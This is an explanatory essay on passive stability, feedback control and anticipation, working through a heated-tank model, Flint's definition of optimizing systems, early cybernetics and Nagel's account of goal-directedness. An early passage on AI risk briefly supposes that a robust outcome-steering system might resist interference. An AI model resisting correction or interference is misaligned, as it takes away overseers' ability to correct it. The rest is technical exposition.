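# Passive stability, feedback control and model-based planning: when can a system act against a threat in advance?

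## What it means to steer an outcome

Passive stability, feedback control and model-based planning are three ways a system can reach or hold an outcome even though something keeps pushing it away. A ball in a bowl rolls back to the bottom after a nudge because of gravity and friction. A thermostat measures a room's temperature and switches the heating on when it falls too low. A planner, such as a household that buys fuel in autumn, works out what different actions would lead to and picks one. Over a long enough time, the results can look alike: the ball sits at the bottom, the room stays near 20 °C, and the house is warm in January.

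The systems differ in how they respond to a threat that has not yet arrived. A ball resting in a bowl does not change when a hand approaches, whereas the household changed its behaviour months before the first frost. The central question is which kind of system is the first that can act against a threat before it does any harm, and what else such a system needs before it protects itself. This matters in the debate on AI risk, where some people expect a system to resist interference because it steers outcomes robustly. Dovetail, a research group that works on the theory of agents, holds that agents seem especially dangerous because, unlike a ball rolling into a valley, they are "trying" to bring about the changes in question. How far "trying" explains the danger depends on what distinguishes the agent from the ball.

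### State, target set and basin

The state of a system is the full list of quantities that, together with its laws of motion, determine what it does next. For the ball, these are position and velocity. In *The ground of optimization*, the AI safety researcher Alex Flint (2020) used terms from dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of how states change over time, to define an "optimizing system". Such a system tends to move toward a small set of states (the target set) from any starting point in a larger set (the basin of attraction), despite disturbances along the way. A disturbance, which Flint calls a "perturbation", is an influence that pushes the system away from its target set. Beyond the edge of the basin, which Flint calls the rim, the system no longer moves toward its old target.

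The definition covers the whole system, including both the part that steers and the part being steered, and doesn't require any of it to be an agent. Flint looks at whether the system recovers, whereas an earlier proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky judged optimization by how improbable an outcome is and how highly some agent ranks it.

A short program for finding the square root of two illustrates these terms. It starts from a guess g, computes the slope of (g² − 2)², subtracts 0.001 times that slope from the guess, and repeats. Overwriting the guess mid-run delays the answer but doesn't prevent it, because the next step starts from the new number. The program therefore steers toward its target, but from a smaller basin than the one Flint gives, which is every number the machine can represent. A start at −1 leads to minus the square root of two, a start at exactly 0 never moves because the slope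 there is zero, and a start above about 22.4 overshoots by more at every step and diverges.

Larger systems can have basins with much stranger shapes. Santa Fe Institute's *When is a basin of attraction like an octopus?* (2021) describes work by Yuanzhao Zhang and Steven Strogatz on a ring of oscillators, each interacting only with those nearby. More than 99% of the points in a basin lay on long "tentacles", outside any cube used to approximate it. Zhang's practical example is the power grid, which settles into normal operation or a blackout depending on its initial state. In systems like these, the size of a push is a poor guide to whether the system will return, because the direction also matters.

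In a review posted under Flint's essay, Vanessa Kosoy called the condition about disturbances redundant, because a system keeps the same tendency after a push that leaves it inside its basin. That is correct for a single push, but a lasting influence, such as a steady draught, changes the system's law of motion and can move the place where it comes to rest.

A ball in a valley meets Flint's definition. The valley is its basin, the bottom is its target set, and the ball recovers from changes of position or speed on the way down. Flint excludes a satellite in orbit because a small change in speed puts it on a slightly different orbit, and it has no tendency to go back. Flint later contradicts this by listing a satellite as an example of a limit cycle, a closed loop of states into which a system stably settles. For an idealised orbit the first classification is correct, because the neighbouring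 orbits are also closed loops and a satellite moved onto one of them stays there.

The bottle cap example comes from Daniel Filan, who pointed out that some definitions would absurdly count the cap as an optimizer because it confines water to a small part of the space the water might occupy. The cap is not an optimizer under Flint's definition, which requires a system to return to its target set, not just stay there. The target set, all the water inside, is no smaller than the basin, and a molecule placed outside does not come back in.

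### How robustly, with what parts, toward which target

Flint compares the systems that qualify on three properties. *Robustness* is the number of dimensions along which a system can absorb disturbances, and how large a disturbance it can absorb along each. The ball can absorb changes in position and speed, but it stops rolling if someone reshapes it into a cube. A self-driving car can still reach its destination after someone moves it to another part of the road, though probably not after someone scrambles the memory that holds its code.

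*Duality* is the degree to which an observer can separate the part of a system that steers from the part it steers. The two are easy to separate when a robot moves a vase. They can't be separated in a tree, which has no component that grows the rest and can sprout a new trunk after someone fells it. Highly dual systems tend to handle disturbances to the thing they steer well, but disturbances to the steering part badly.

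*Retargetability* is how easily a microscopic change can give the system a new target set while leaving it otherwise as capable as before. Changing a few memory cells can make the robot move the vase to a different place. No comparable change makes a ball roll somewhere else, and making a tree grow differently shaped leaves would require the same genetic edit in all its cells at once. Flint does not rate a thermostat, but it would score fairly high on both duality and retargetability, because the heater is distinct from the room and turning the dial changes the target.

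Flint places a ball in a valley and a robot that helps the ball past obstacles on a continuous gradient of robustness. A system's position on that gradient does not show how it achieves its robustness, since a ball in a deep bowl may withstand more disturbance than a badly built thermostat. *Defining optimization* raises a related worry under the heading "boring optimization". Most definitions count any system with an attractor (another word for a target set), even an extremely simple one, while most people care about optimization because it is surprising or impressive. Robustness, duality and retargetability also leave out time, so a system can have all three whether it starts to respond an hour before a threat strikes or an hour after.

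### Two older classifications

Attempts to classify systems by the means they use predate AI. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) proposed a classification that became central to the founding of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the classification grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's unsuccessful wartime attempt to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device to forecast where an aircraft would be when a shell reached it. Engineers already knew negative feedback from steam-engine governors and household thermostats. The new step was to apply one analysis to machines, animals and people.

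The classification first separates active behaviour, in which the object itself supplies the energy of its output, from passive behaviour, in which the energy comes from outside, as with a thrown object or a soaring bird. Active behaviour is further classed as purposeful if an observer may interpret it as aiming at a final condition, in which the object reaches a definite relation to another object or event. A target-seeking torpedo meets this definition, but a clock does not, because its movement, though orderly, leads to no particular end state.

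"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" divides purposeful behaviour into behaviour with feedback and behaviour without it. Feedback here means control by the remaining error, the gap between the object's present state and its goal. A frog strikes at a fly too fast for any signal from the eye to correct the movement, so the strike is purposeful but has no feedback. Behaviour with feedback can be predictive or non-predictive. A cat chasing a mouse is predictive because it runs toward where the mouse will be, whereas an amoeba only follows the current position of a source.

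A cat chasing a mouse makes a first-order prediction, because it needs to predict only the mouse's path. Throwing a stone at a moving target takes a second-order prediction, because the thrower must also predict the stone's path. Shooting with a bow takes a prediction of still higher order. Sensors limit what can be predicted. A bloodhound following a trail makes no prediction, because scent carries information about place but not time.

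The weak point of the scheme is the phrase "may be interpreted", which its three authors knew was vague. In 1950 the philosopher Richard Taylor attacked their criteria for purpose, their definition of behaviour and much else in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*. Rosenblueth and Wiener replied that Taylor seemed to object to almost everything in their paper.

The 1943 scheme differs from the division into passive stability, feedback and planning in several ways. The ball is excluded early because it supplies none of its own energy, so its behaviour is not active, and only active behaviour can be purposeful. Prediction is a subclass of feedback, which leaves no clear place for a device that acts on a warning and never measures its own error. Rosenblueth and colleagues also write that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, which is hard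 to reconcile with their own class of purposeful behaviour without it. The scheme has no category for planning. The cat extrapolates one path, and the orders of prediction count how many paths an animal must foresee, with no reference to alternative actions it might compare. Finally, Rosenblueth and colleagues deliberately consider only inputs and outputs, but the difference between extrapolating and planning lies partly in internal structure.

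The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, began his account of regulation with survival. A mouse survives an encounter with a cat if it ends up in one of the states that count as a living mouse, which means that certain "essential variables" have stayed within limits. A regulator keeps the effects of disturbances from reaching these variables. Ashby imagined choosing between two heated water-baths after testing each for a day against similar disturbances. The better bath is the one whose temperature record shows no sign of the disturbances.

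Ashby describes two extreme ways of achieving this. A tortoise's shell is a passive block, which reduces bites and blows to almost nothing by the time they reach the soft tissue. A fencer without armour relies on a defence that "gets information about the disturbance to come", prepares for it and parries. Ashby regards the two as fundamentally the same because both keep the essential variables steady. This is fair as a statement about results, but it hides the main difference in timing. The shell is equally hard whether or not a predator comes. It needs no information about the attack, which shows that a system can prevent harm without acting on a warning. The fencer combines several methods that should be distinguished, since he reacts to a blade already in motion, corrects his own hand as it moves, and may plan two exchanges ahead.

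A later scheme from the same tradition comes closer to the distinctions the question requires. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Buffering, feedback, feedforward* (Francis Heylighen and Cliff Joslyn, 2001) distinguishes passive absorption (an insulated wall), feedback, which corrects an error after it has appeared (a thermostat), and feedforward, which acts on a signal of the disturbance itself (a thermostat with an extra sensor outdoors). Unlike the 1943 paper, it separates feedforward from feedback, but it still has no category for a system that compares possible actions. The table classifies four systems under the three schemes. Some of these classifications are matters of judgement, especially those of the planner.

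| System | 1943 classification | Shell-to-fencer range | Buffering, feedback, feedforward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in a bowl | Passive, so never purposeful | Nearest the shell | Nearest buffering |
| Thermostat | Purposeful, with feedback, non-predictive | Between the extremes | Feedback |
| Heater that reads only an outdoor sensor | Purposeful, without feedback | Toward the fencer | Feedforward |
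| Planner that corrects itself as it goes | Purposeful, with feedback, predictive | Nearest the fencer | Feedforward combined with feedback |

### A tank of water, anticipation and lead time

A heated tank of water is simple enough to work out by hand and still allows every kind of control. Let x be the difference in degrees between the temperature of the water and its target. It obeys

dx/dt = −0.1x + u + d

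with time in minutes. The left side is the rate at which the deviation changes. The term −0.1x stands for the exchange of heat with the surroundings: water that is 5 degrees too warm cools, through this term alone, at half a degree per minute. The heater's action is u and the disturbance is d, both in degrees per minute. Zero for u means the heater's ordinary setting, at which the undisturbed tank rests at its target, so a negative u means less heat than usual.

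The state of this system is a single number, x. It is also the controlled variable, the quantity that the regulator (the heater and whatever controls it) has to keep near a desired value. The target set is x = 0. With u and d both at zero, x shrinks to about 37% of its value every ten minutes from any starting point, so the basin of attraction is the whole number line. A real tank can freeze or boil, so its basin has a boundary.

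Suppose someone opens a valve at minute 0 and cold water takes five minutes to run through a pipe to the tank. From minute 5 onward, the water cools the tank by one degree per minute, so d = −1. If the tank starts at its target and the heater keeps to its ordinary setting, x stays at zero until minute 5, and the tank's temperature gives no warning. *Anticipation* means acting on information about a disturbance before it has moved the controlled variable. *Lead time* is the interval between the first usable sign of the disturbance and its effect on the controlled variable. A sensor on the valve gives a lead time of five minutes, a sensor in the pipe one minute upstream of the tank gives one minute, and a thermometer in the tank gives none.

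Both parts of the definition of anticipation matter. A heater on a timer that happens to come on at minute 3 does not anticipate the cold, because it would have come on even with the valve shut. A heater can anticipate the cold without starting early. If the valve's signal switches it to u = 1 at exactly minute 5, when the cold arrives, the two influences cancel and x never leaves zero. Switching on at minute 3 in response to the signal also counts as anticipation. The water is then about 1.8 degrees too warm when the cold arrives, but the heater caused that change, not the disturbance.

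The definition does not specify how a regulator turns a sign into an action. The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen included an answer in his definition of an anticipatory system, which Chrisley quotes in *Some Foundational Issues Concerning Anticipatory Systems*. Such a system contains "a predictive model of itself and/or of its environment" and changes its state according to what the model predicts for a later moment. Rosen also required the model to run faster than the world it models, as Soto-Astorga and Letelier explain in *Anticipation and Structural Coupling*. They class current AI systems, including large language models, as merely reactive in Rosen's sense.

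Under Rosen's definition, a valve sensor wired directly to the heater would probably not count as anticipating, however well it protected the tank. Adopting that definition would settle whether anticipation requires a model before anyone had examined a case. Usage also varies. *The ADaptation and Anticipation Model (ADAM) of sensorimotor synchronization*, a paper on how people coordinate their movements with a rhythm, reports a distinction between "weak" anticipation, which relies on a model of the environment, and "strong" anticipation, which arises from regularities between a system and its surroundings and needs no model.

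Chrisley points out that an anticipation involves two times, the time at which it occurs and the time it concerns. This holds on any of these definitions. Lead time limits how far apart the two can be, and it can be zero. Brotzge and Erickson (2008), in *NWS tornado warnings with zero or negative lead times*, found that the US National Weather Service issued slightly more than 10% of its tornado warnings from 2000 to 2004 just as the tornado formed or some minutes later. Forecasters measure lead time from when they issue the warning. Measuring from the first usable sign gives a longer lead time whenever that sign appeared before anyone acted on it. Likewise, the pipe and the sensor's position determine the lead time in the tank, but a slow heater can use up all five minutes of it.

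## Passive stability: returning without sensing

A system is passively stable if it returns to its target set through its own physics, with no sensor and no separately powered corrective action. For example, a water tank whose heater stays at its ordinary setting recovers once cold water stops flowing in, because water below the target temperature loses less heat to the room than the heater supplies. Five minutes of lead time make no difference to this tank, since the heater's output does not change in response to the cold.

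### Why a ball settles in a bowl

A ball of mass m at height h above the bottom of a bowl has potential energy V = mgh, where g is the strength of gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. Let s be the ball's distance from the bottom, measured along the surface. Gravity pulls the ball along the slope with the force

F = −dV/ds

The minus sign means the force points toward lower energy. It points left on the right side of the bottom, points right on the left side, and is zero at the bottom.

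This restoring force does not make the ball settle. The ball reaches the bottom at full speed and climbs the other side, and without friction it would swing back and forth forever. Suppose that friction opposes the motion with a force cv, proportional to the speed v. The total energy, E = ½mv² + V, then changes at the rate

dE/dt = −cv²

The right side is never positive, so the energy never rises. It stops falling for an instant when the ball turns round high on the wall, because v is zero there, but the slope sets the ball moving again. Only at the bottom can the ball stay at rest. (The calculation leaves out the ball's spin, and also the dry friction that can hold a real ball slightly to one side.)

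The energy E is a Lyapunov function, meaning that it depends only on the system's state, has its lowest value on the target set and never rises as the system moves. Engineers can use such a function to show where a system will settle without solving the equations of motion. For the tank with u and d at zero, x² is a Lyapunov function because it shrinks at the rate 0.2x².

Energy also sets a lower limit on the size of the basin. If the rim of the bowl is 5 centimetres above the bottom, a ball at the bottom needs a speed of about 1 metre per second to reach it (from ½v² = gh), so any slower kick leaves the ball inside. Some faster kicks also leave it inside, because friction takes energy from the ball on the way up. Raising the rim to 20 centimetres doubles the speed needed. If a hand instead carries the ball slowly up the wall and lets go, the ball returns unless the hand has carried it as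 far as the rim.

Past the rim, the slope faces outward. The law of motion is the same and the ball's energy still never rises, but that energy now falls as the ball rolls down to the floor. The ball would need energy to climb back, and friction has already turned that energy into heat.

### A lasting push moves the resting point

The cold stream that reaches the tank at minute 5 is not a single kick, because it continues. With u = 0 and d = −1, the tank obeys

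dx/dt = −0.1x − 1

and comes to rest where the right side is zero, at x = −10. The water is 6.3 degrees too cold ten minutes after the stream arrives and 9.5 degrees too cold after thirty. The old Lyapunov function now rises as the tank cools, while a new one, (x + 10)², falls. The tank is as stable as before, but around the wrong temperature. If someone shuts the valve, it drifts back to its target.

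In general, the temperature error settles at d divided by the coefficient of heat exchange, which is 0.1 here. Doubling the coefficient to 0.2 would halve the error to 5 degrees, but no finite coefficient would remove it. A higher coefficient also makes the water respond faster to changes in the surrounding temperature. If the surroundings became 10 degrees colder and the heater's output stayed the same, the water would end up 10 degrees colder whatever the coefficient, because insulation would only delay the change.

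### Keels, feathers and walking machines

Engineers often build passive stability into machines. A sailing yacht carries lead or iron low in its keel. The yacht's weight acts downward through its centre of gravity, and the water pushes upward through the centre of the submerged volume. When the boat heels, these two forces no longer line up, and together they turn the hull back upright. Their leverage grows with the angle at first, then shrinks, and for an ocean-going yacht it often reverses at around 120 degrees. Beyond that angle, the same two forces hold the boat upside down. In a steady wind, the boat sails at a constant lean instead of returning fully upright.

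The feathers on an arrow put most of the air's sideways force behind the centre of mass. If the arrow swings to one side, the air strikes the feathers at an angle and pushes the tail back into line. This realigns the arrow with the air flowing past it but does not restore its aim, so an arrow that clips a twig straightens out and continues along its new path. Unlike the target-seeking torpedo of the 1943 classification, the arrow does not steer toward a particular object.

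Passive stability is possible even in walking, where a person on one leg is always about to fall. McGeer (1990) described a class of two-legged machines that, once started on a shallow slope, settle into a steady gait with no active control and no energy source except gravity. Collins, Wisse and Ruina (2001) later built a three-dimensional version with knees, curved feet and swinging arms. It stands 85 centimetres tall, weighs 4.8 kilograms and walks down a 3.1-degree slope at about half a metre per second, using 1.3 watts. It has no motor or battery. Gravity supplies all of the power, because a 4.8-kilogram machine that descends 2.8 centimetres every second releases 1.3 watts.

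The target set of such a walker is a repeating cycle of positions and speeds. *Essentials of Dynamic Walking* points out that the walker is unstable within each step, like an upside-down pendulum, and that only the cycle as a whole has to be stable. We therefore look for a return by comparing one step with the next. In the simplest model, the slope adds a fixed energy G during each step and the impact of the foot leaves a fraction r of the total. If K is the energy of motion just after one footfall, it becomes r(K + G) just after the next. With r = 0.6 and G = 1, the steady value is 1.5. A shove that raises K to 2.5 leaves 2.1 after one step, then 1.86, then about 1.72. K moves back toward the steady value because a fast step loses more energy on impact than the slope adds, while a slow step loses less. If K is too low, however, the walker cannot swing over its standing leg and the walk ends.

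### The border with feedback

A spring pulls a weight back with a force proportional to its displacement, and a simple controller can do the same. If the tank's heater added 0.4 degrees per minute for every degree the tank was too cold, the tank would obey dx/dt = −0.5x + d. A leakier tank with no regulator could obey the same equation. In steady weather we could not tell the two apart from their temperature records, so any difference must lie in how their parts produce the result.

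Both passive stability and feedback control can involve a loop, so the presence of one doesn't distinguish them. *Homeostasis and Causal Control* (Weinberger, 2025) compares a bathtub with the Watt governor, which uses spinning weights to regulate a steam engine. In the bathtub, deeper water raises the pressure at the drain, which increases the outflow and lowers the depth. Widening the drain increases the outflow only for a while, because the depth then falls until outflow equals inflow again. In the governor, a faster engine throws the weights outward, which reduces the steam and slows the engine. In each system, a quantity affects its own rate of change, so both have negative feedback in this broad sense. *Some Problems with the Concept of 'Feedback'* (Wimsatt, 1970) noted that defenders and critics of the 1943 scheme both accepted the concept of feedback on largely intuitive grounds.

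One proposed criterion for distinguishing passive stability from feedback control is whether the system uses a separate source of energy. A spring returns only the energy that the disturbance put into it, whereas a thermostat relies on a boiler. *Port-Hamiltonian nonlinear systems* (2024) presents a theory that fits this criterion, since it models physical systems as connected elements that store, dissipate or route energy. Engineers call a component passive if it cannot give out more energy than went in. *Impedance and Interaction Control*, a text on robots that touch things, explains that a controlled machine that is stable on its own can become unstable when it comes into contact with an environment that is also stable. A weight on a spring cannot shake more and more violently against a passive wall, because nothing supplies the extra energy.

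The energy criterion is too broad a test for feedback, though, because it includes systems that have nothing like a controller. The passive walker gets energy from the slope at every step, and the arrow's feathers get theirs from the arrow's speed through the air, so both draw on a supply other than the disturbance.

Whether a system uses a sensor and a signal seems to be a better test of whether its stability is passive. Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mistakes in action* that living things respond to a marker of an event, not to the event itself. Their main example is blood clotting. Platelets have no receptor for injury, but they respond to a short sequence of amino acids on collagen, a protein that a torn blood vessel exposes. Because the marker and the injury are different things, a clot can mistakenly form where there is no wound and block an artery. A ball in a bowl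 cannot make this kind of mistake, because its return to the bottom does not depend on a marker of its position.

A sensor also helps with what Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, calls the problem of failure. If a goal is whatever a system's behaviour reliably reaches, it is hard to say what the goal is when the system never reaches it. A thermostat in a house too cold for its boiler still detects that the house is below the temperature set on its dial, and keeps the boiler on. But nothing about a ball that has rolled over the rim of a bowl identifies the bottom as its goal.

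It is hard to decide what counts as a sensor. Weinberger points out that the arms of the governor both measure the engine's speed and move the steam valve, so no part only measures. Willems (1997), in *On Interconnections, Control, and Feedback*, went further, using a physical example to argue that the loop of inputs and outputs is less universal than engineers had learned to believe, and treated control more generally as the connection of one system to another. On that view, someone who chooses the springs and dampers of a car is doing control design even though the finished suspension contains no signal. This use of the word "control" is reasonable, but it covers both passive stability and feedback.

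### Nagel's condition and the marble

Philosophers met the same problem when they tried to define goal-directed behaviour. The philosopher of science Ernest Nagel held that a goal-directed system is plastic, meaning it can reach the same outcome from different starting points or by different paths, and persistent, meaning it compensates for disturbances within some range. The philosopher Mark Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, objects that a marble in a bowl has both properties, yet nobody thinks it has a goal. Nagel recognised that if plasticity and persistence were enough, nearly every process that restores an equilibrium would count as goal-directed, and the term would distinguish nothing.

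Nagel's answer was an independence condition, adapted from the biologist Gerd Sommerhoff. At any given moment, the value of one variable must be compatible with any value of the others, within certain limits. Nagel meant the condition to exclude behaviour that follows from simple physical law, such as the marble's, but Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, calls it somewhat obscure. The main uncertainty is which variables have to be independent.

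Bedau considers several possible requirements. If any two variables are enough, a pendulum on a rubber band qualifies, because air temperature changes its length. If there must be two independent restoring forces, a steel pendulum above a magnet qualifies. Requiring the forces to be coordinated excludes the magnetic pendulum, but it also excludes Nagel's own example of the kidneys and muscles, which keep mammalian blood at about 90% water but respond only to the blood, not to each other. Requiring a complicated causal chain does not help either, because a pendulum whose length depends on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge has such a chain and is still a pendulum.

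A more promising reading requires the disturbing variables to be independent of the restoring ones. Andrew Woodfield objected that in a goal-directed system that works properly, the restoring force matches the disturbing force, so the two are not independent. Nagel replied that they only have to be independent apart from the connection that the system itself creates. If a Watt governor is disconnected from its engine, any engine speed is compatible with any spread of the governor's arms. They are connected because of how the machine was built, not because of a law of nature. Bedau answered that if the bowl is shattered, the marble's disturbing and restoring forces no longer balance either, so the marble also passes Nagel's test.

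This refutes the condition as Nagel stated it, but the two acts of dismantling differ. Disconnecting the governor's arms from its valve leaves both working. The arms still rise and fall with the speed of whatever turns them, and the valve still lets steam through. Shattering the bowl destroys what pushes the marble back. The slope under the marble already determines the force, so no link carries the marble's position to another part that then supplies it.

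Nagel's version also depends on what people know. In 1961 he wrote that systems once classed as teleological, such as falling heavy bodies and rising smoke, lost that status as physics improved. Suppes (2012), in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, quotes the passage and reports that Nagel did not object to a definition that refers to known laws, because he regarded it as an honest admission of the state of science. A test that involves cutting a link does not have this weakness, since the result of the cut does not depend on what physicists believe.

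### The criterion that survives

A toilet tank shows what such a test should require. A float rises with the water and closes the inlet valve through a rod. If the rod is detached, the float still follows the water and the valve can still control the flow. With the rod attached, lifting the float by hand stops the water even when the tank is nearly empty. The bathtub has no counterpart to the rod, because nobody can separate the depth of the water from the pressure at the drain.

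Moving a spring's anchor while the weight stays in place also seems to falsify a reading, because the force changes as though the weight had moved. But whoever moves the anchor supplies all the energy that the spring later gives back, whereas lifting the float takes very little energy compared with the work the water mains can do. The criterion therefore needs parts of all three proposals. A system has feedback if a link between the controlled variable and the corrective action can be cut or falsified while the parts on both sides still work, and if that link controls energy it does not supply. The ratio between the energy needed to operate the link and the energy it controls can vary, so some cases will be borderline.

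Daisyworld, a model of an imaginary planet that Andrew Watson and James Lovelock published in 1983, is a useful test of this criterion. Dark daisies absorb starlight and warm their surroundings, while white daisies reflect it and cool them. Both kinds grow best at 22.5 °C. When the star is dim, dark daisies have the advantage because they are warmer than the ground around them. As the star brightens, white daisies take over. The planet's temperature stays within a narrow range while the star's output changes greatly, until the heat kills the white daisies and the temperature jumps. Alicea, Hough and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good" Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems*, attribute this stability to closed-loop feedback. They mention that the model is sometimes used as an example of "rein control", in which corrections in opposite directions hold a system on course, as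 a pair of reins does.

Daisyworld has feedback, although no part of the planet is only a temperature sensor and no part stores a target for the planet as a whole. The daisies, like the governor's arms, both measure and act, so a criterion that required a dedicated sensor would wrongly group Daisyworld with the ball. If every daisy were painted the same grey as the soil, the daisies would still grow and die according to the temperature, but the planet's temperature would simply follow the star, as if the governor had been disconnected. Warming only the daisies' roots would give them a false temperature signal, which would change how much of the ground each kind covers and so how much starlight the planet absorbs.

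| System | Energy supply apart from the disturbance | Dedicated sensor | Link that can be cut or falsified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in a bowl, weight on a spring | No | No | No |
| Feathered arrow | Yes, its forward motion | No | No |
| Passive walker | Yes, the slope | No | No |
| Toilet tank with a float | Yes, the water mains | Yes | Yes |
| Watt governor | Yes, steam | No, the arms also act | Yes |
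| Daisyworld | Yes, starlight | No, the daisies also act | Yes |

Bedau would not accept any causal test as a definition of goal-directedness, and proposes instead that the marble lacks a goal because its behaviour benefits nobody. If an imaginary animal kept its balance using a marble in a bowl-shaped organ, the marble would move exactly as before but would now be part of a goal-directed system. Bedau may be right about goals, but benefit does not affect when a system can respond, since a marble that benefits an animal starts to roll no sooner than any other. The example also fits the causal test, because the marble in the organ works as a sensor and the animal's muscles do the correcting.

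### Why a passive system cannot anticipate

The force that disturbs a passive system also causes its response. A spring pulls back because something has stretched it, and a keel rights a boat that has already heeled. In the tank, the only restoring term is −0.1x, which stays at zero until the cold water arrives, and nothing in the equation depends on whether the valve is open. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, describe goals as temporary attractors, but they require goal-directed behaviour to begin with an act that the system initiates in relation to its goal. A resting ball doesn't meet this requirement, because it moves only when something pushes it.

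A cable from the valve to the heater would let the tank respond before the cold arrived, but passive systems lack this kind of link.

A passive system can be designed to withstand an expected disturbance. A designer who expects hard knocks may raise the rim of the bowl from 5 centimetres to 20, so that a ball moving at 1.5 metres per second no longer escapes. The designer has acted on information about the knocks before they come, and would have left the bowl shallow if the expected knocks had been gentler. Only the designer has anticipated anything, because the finished bowl is 20 centimetres deep whether or not a knock is coming.

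## Error-correcting feedback: thermostats and the homeostat

A thermometer connected to the tank's heater gives the water a second way to return to its target temperature, using energy from the mains. This is error-correcting feedback. Engineers define the error as the difference between the controlled variable's actual and desired values. In the tank, the error is x.

### The parts of the loop

A feedback loop has a sensor, a desired value, a comparison and an action. In the tank, the thermometer measures the temperature, a dial sets the desired value, a circuit subtracts one from the other, and the heater gives more or less heat depending on the difference. The heat changes the temperature that the thermometer measures next, which closes the loop.

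These parts don't have to be separate components. A toilet tank has a desired water level without a dial or any arithmetic. *The Engineering of Purpose*, a chapter of *The Things We Do*, explains that moving the float along the rod changes the level at which the valve closes, so the geometry of the rod provides both the desired value and the comparison. The chapter traces the device to Ktesibios, a barber and mechanic in Alexandria in the third century BC, who needed a steady flow of water for a clock.

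The action also has to oppose the error, which makes the feedback negative. Positive feedback adds to the error and drives a system to an extreme. For example, a microphone too close to its loudspeaker picks up the amplified sound and sends it back through the amplifier, producing a howl.

### Proportional control

Most household thermostats switch a boiler fully on or fully off. A heater that responds in proportion to the error is easier to analyse. Suppose that

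u = −0.9x

so that every degree of cold brings 0.9 degrees per minute of extra heating. The number 0.9 is the gain. The tank then obeys

dx/dt = −0.1x − 0.9x + d = −x + d

When the cold stream arrives at minute 5 (d = −1), the temperature falls and settles 1 degree below its target. Without the regulator, it would have fallen by 10 degrees.

The last degree of error remains because the heater adds extra heat only when the water is below its target. The cold stream cools the water by 1 degree per minute. When the water is one degree below target, the heater adds an extra 0.9 degrees per minute, and the cooler water loses 0.1 degrees per minute less to its surroundings. Together, these offset the cooling from the stream. If the water returned to its target, the extra heating would stop and the temperature would fall again.

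A gain of K leaves a lasting error of 1/(0.1 + K), so a gain of 9.9 would reduce it to a tenth of a degree. But no gain improves the heater's response at the instant the cold arrives. At that instant x is zero, so u is zero too, and the water starts to cool at one degree per minute, as it would with no regulator.

The heater starts late, but it responds to causes that nobody has listed. The thermometer's reading falls in the same way whether the cold comes from the pipe, an open door or a weak heating element. Harold Black, an engineer at Bell Laboratories, used this principle in 1927 to build telephone amplifiers for undersea cables. According to The Things We Do, the vacuum tubes lost amplification every year and had to work on the ocean floor for perhaps twenty years without maintenance. Black built amplifiers with far more amplification than the cable needed and used negative feedback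 to discard most of it.

Feedback can keep a circuit's amplification nearly constant even as its tubes weaken. If an amplifier multiplies a signal by A, and the circuit subtracts a hundredth of the output from the input, the overall amplification is A/(1 + A/100). This is about 99 when A is 10,000, and still about 98 if the tubes weaken enough to halve A to 5,000.

### Integral control

A regulator can remove the lasting error by also responding to the total of its past errors. Engineers call this integral control. Suppose that the heater follows the rule

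u = −0.9x − 0.25 × (the sum of x over time)

The sum is in degree-minutes, so water that is one degree too cold for four minutes adds −4. At −4, the new term alone supplies 1 degree per minute of heating. The cold stream cools the water at the same rate, so the heater can now hold the water at its target with no error. We can regard the stored sum as a crude model of the disturbance, since it settles at a value proportional to d.

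If t is the number of minutes since the cold arrived, the temperature follows

x = −te^(−t/2)

The water is coldest at t = 2, when it is about 0.74 degrees below its target. With proportional control alone, it would have been 0.86 degrees below at that moment. By t = 10, the error is less than a tenth of a degree, and it keeps shrinking.

The heater cannot avoid the dip, because it detects the disturbance only through the dip. To balance this stream, the sum of past errors has to reach −4, and it changes only while the water is off target. Multiplying the sum by a number larger than 0.25 would shrink the required total, but never to zero. Adding a term that responds to how fast the temperature is falling would bring some of the heating forward, but only after the temperature had begun to fall.

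The memory can also cause an error. After someone shuts the valve and the last cold water has run through the pipe, the heater still supplies the extra degree per minute, so the water rises to 0.74 degrees above its target before the sum returns to zero.

### Delay and oscillation

So far the heater has responded instantly, which no real heater can do. Suppose instead that it responds at each moment to the temperature τ minutes earlier. With proportional control alone,

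dx/dt = −0.1x(t) − 0.9x(t − τ) + d

If τ is 3 minutes, the water is 2.6 degrees too cold before the heater adds any heat. The heater then works from readings that are three minutes old, so it is still adding heat when the water passes its resting temperature, and the water becomes too warm.

The swings die out if the lag is short and grow if it is long. At the boundary, they keep a constant size. For a constant swing that advances by ω radians per minute, the equation gives ω² = 0.9² − 0.1² = 0.8 and cos(ωτ) = −1/9, so one full swing takes about 7 minutes and the lag τ is about 1.9 minutes. With any longer lag, the swings grow until the heater reaches the limits of its power.

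Lowering the gain allows a longer lag but leaves a larger lasting error. The table gives both for the cold stream with d = −1.

| Gain | Integral term | Lasting error | Lag beyond which swings grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | None | 5 degrees | Swings never grow |
| 0.3 | None | 2.5 degrees | 6.8 minutes |
| 0.9 | None | 1 degree | 1.9 minutes |
| 9.9 | None | 0.1 degrees | 10 seconds |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | Zero | 1.5 minutes |

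The founders of cybernetics thought the same fault might explain a disorder of movement. Rosenblueth and colleagues described a machine that steers toward a moving light, overshoots, receives a stronger signal to turn back and overshoots again by more. They compared it with patients who have a diseased cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain. Such a patient shows no obvious trouble at rest, but when he carries a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings more and more widely until the water spills.

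According to *Organisms as Agents* (Nahas, 2025), a doctoral thesis on purpose in living things, Wiener and Bigelow noticed the fault in machines first. Wiener then asked Rosenblueth whether any patient behaved this way, and Rosenblueth immediately named a known condition, purpose tremor. The three later suggested that the main function of the cerebellum is to control feedback in purposeful movement. The similar swings were a good reason to investigate this hypothesis, but they do not prove a similar cause.

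### Why error alone cannot give perfect regulation

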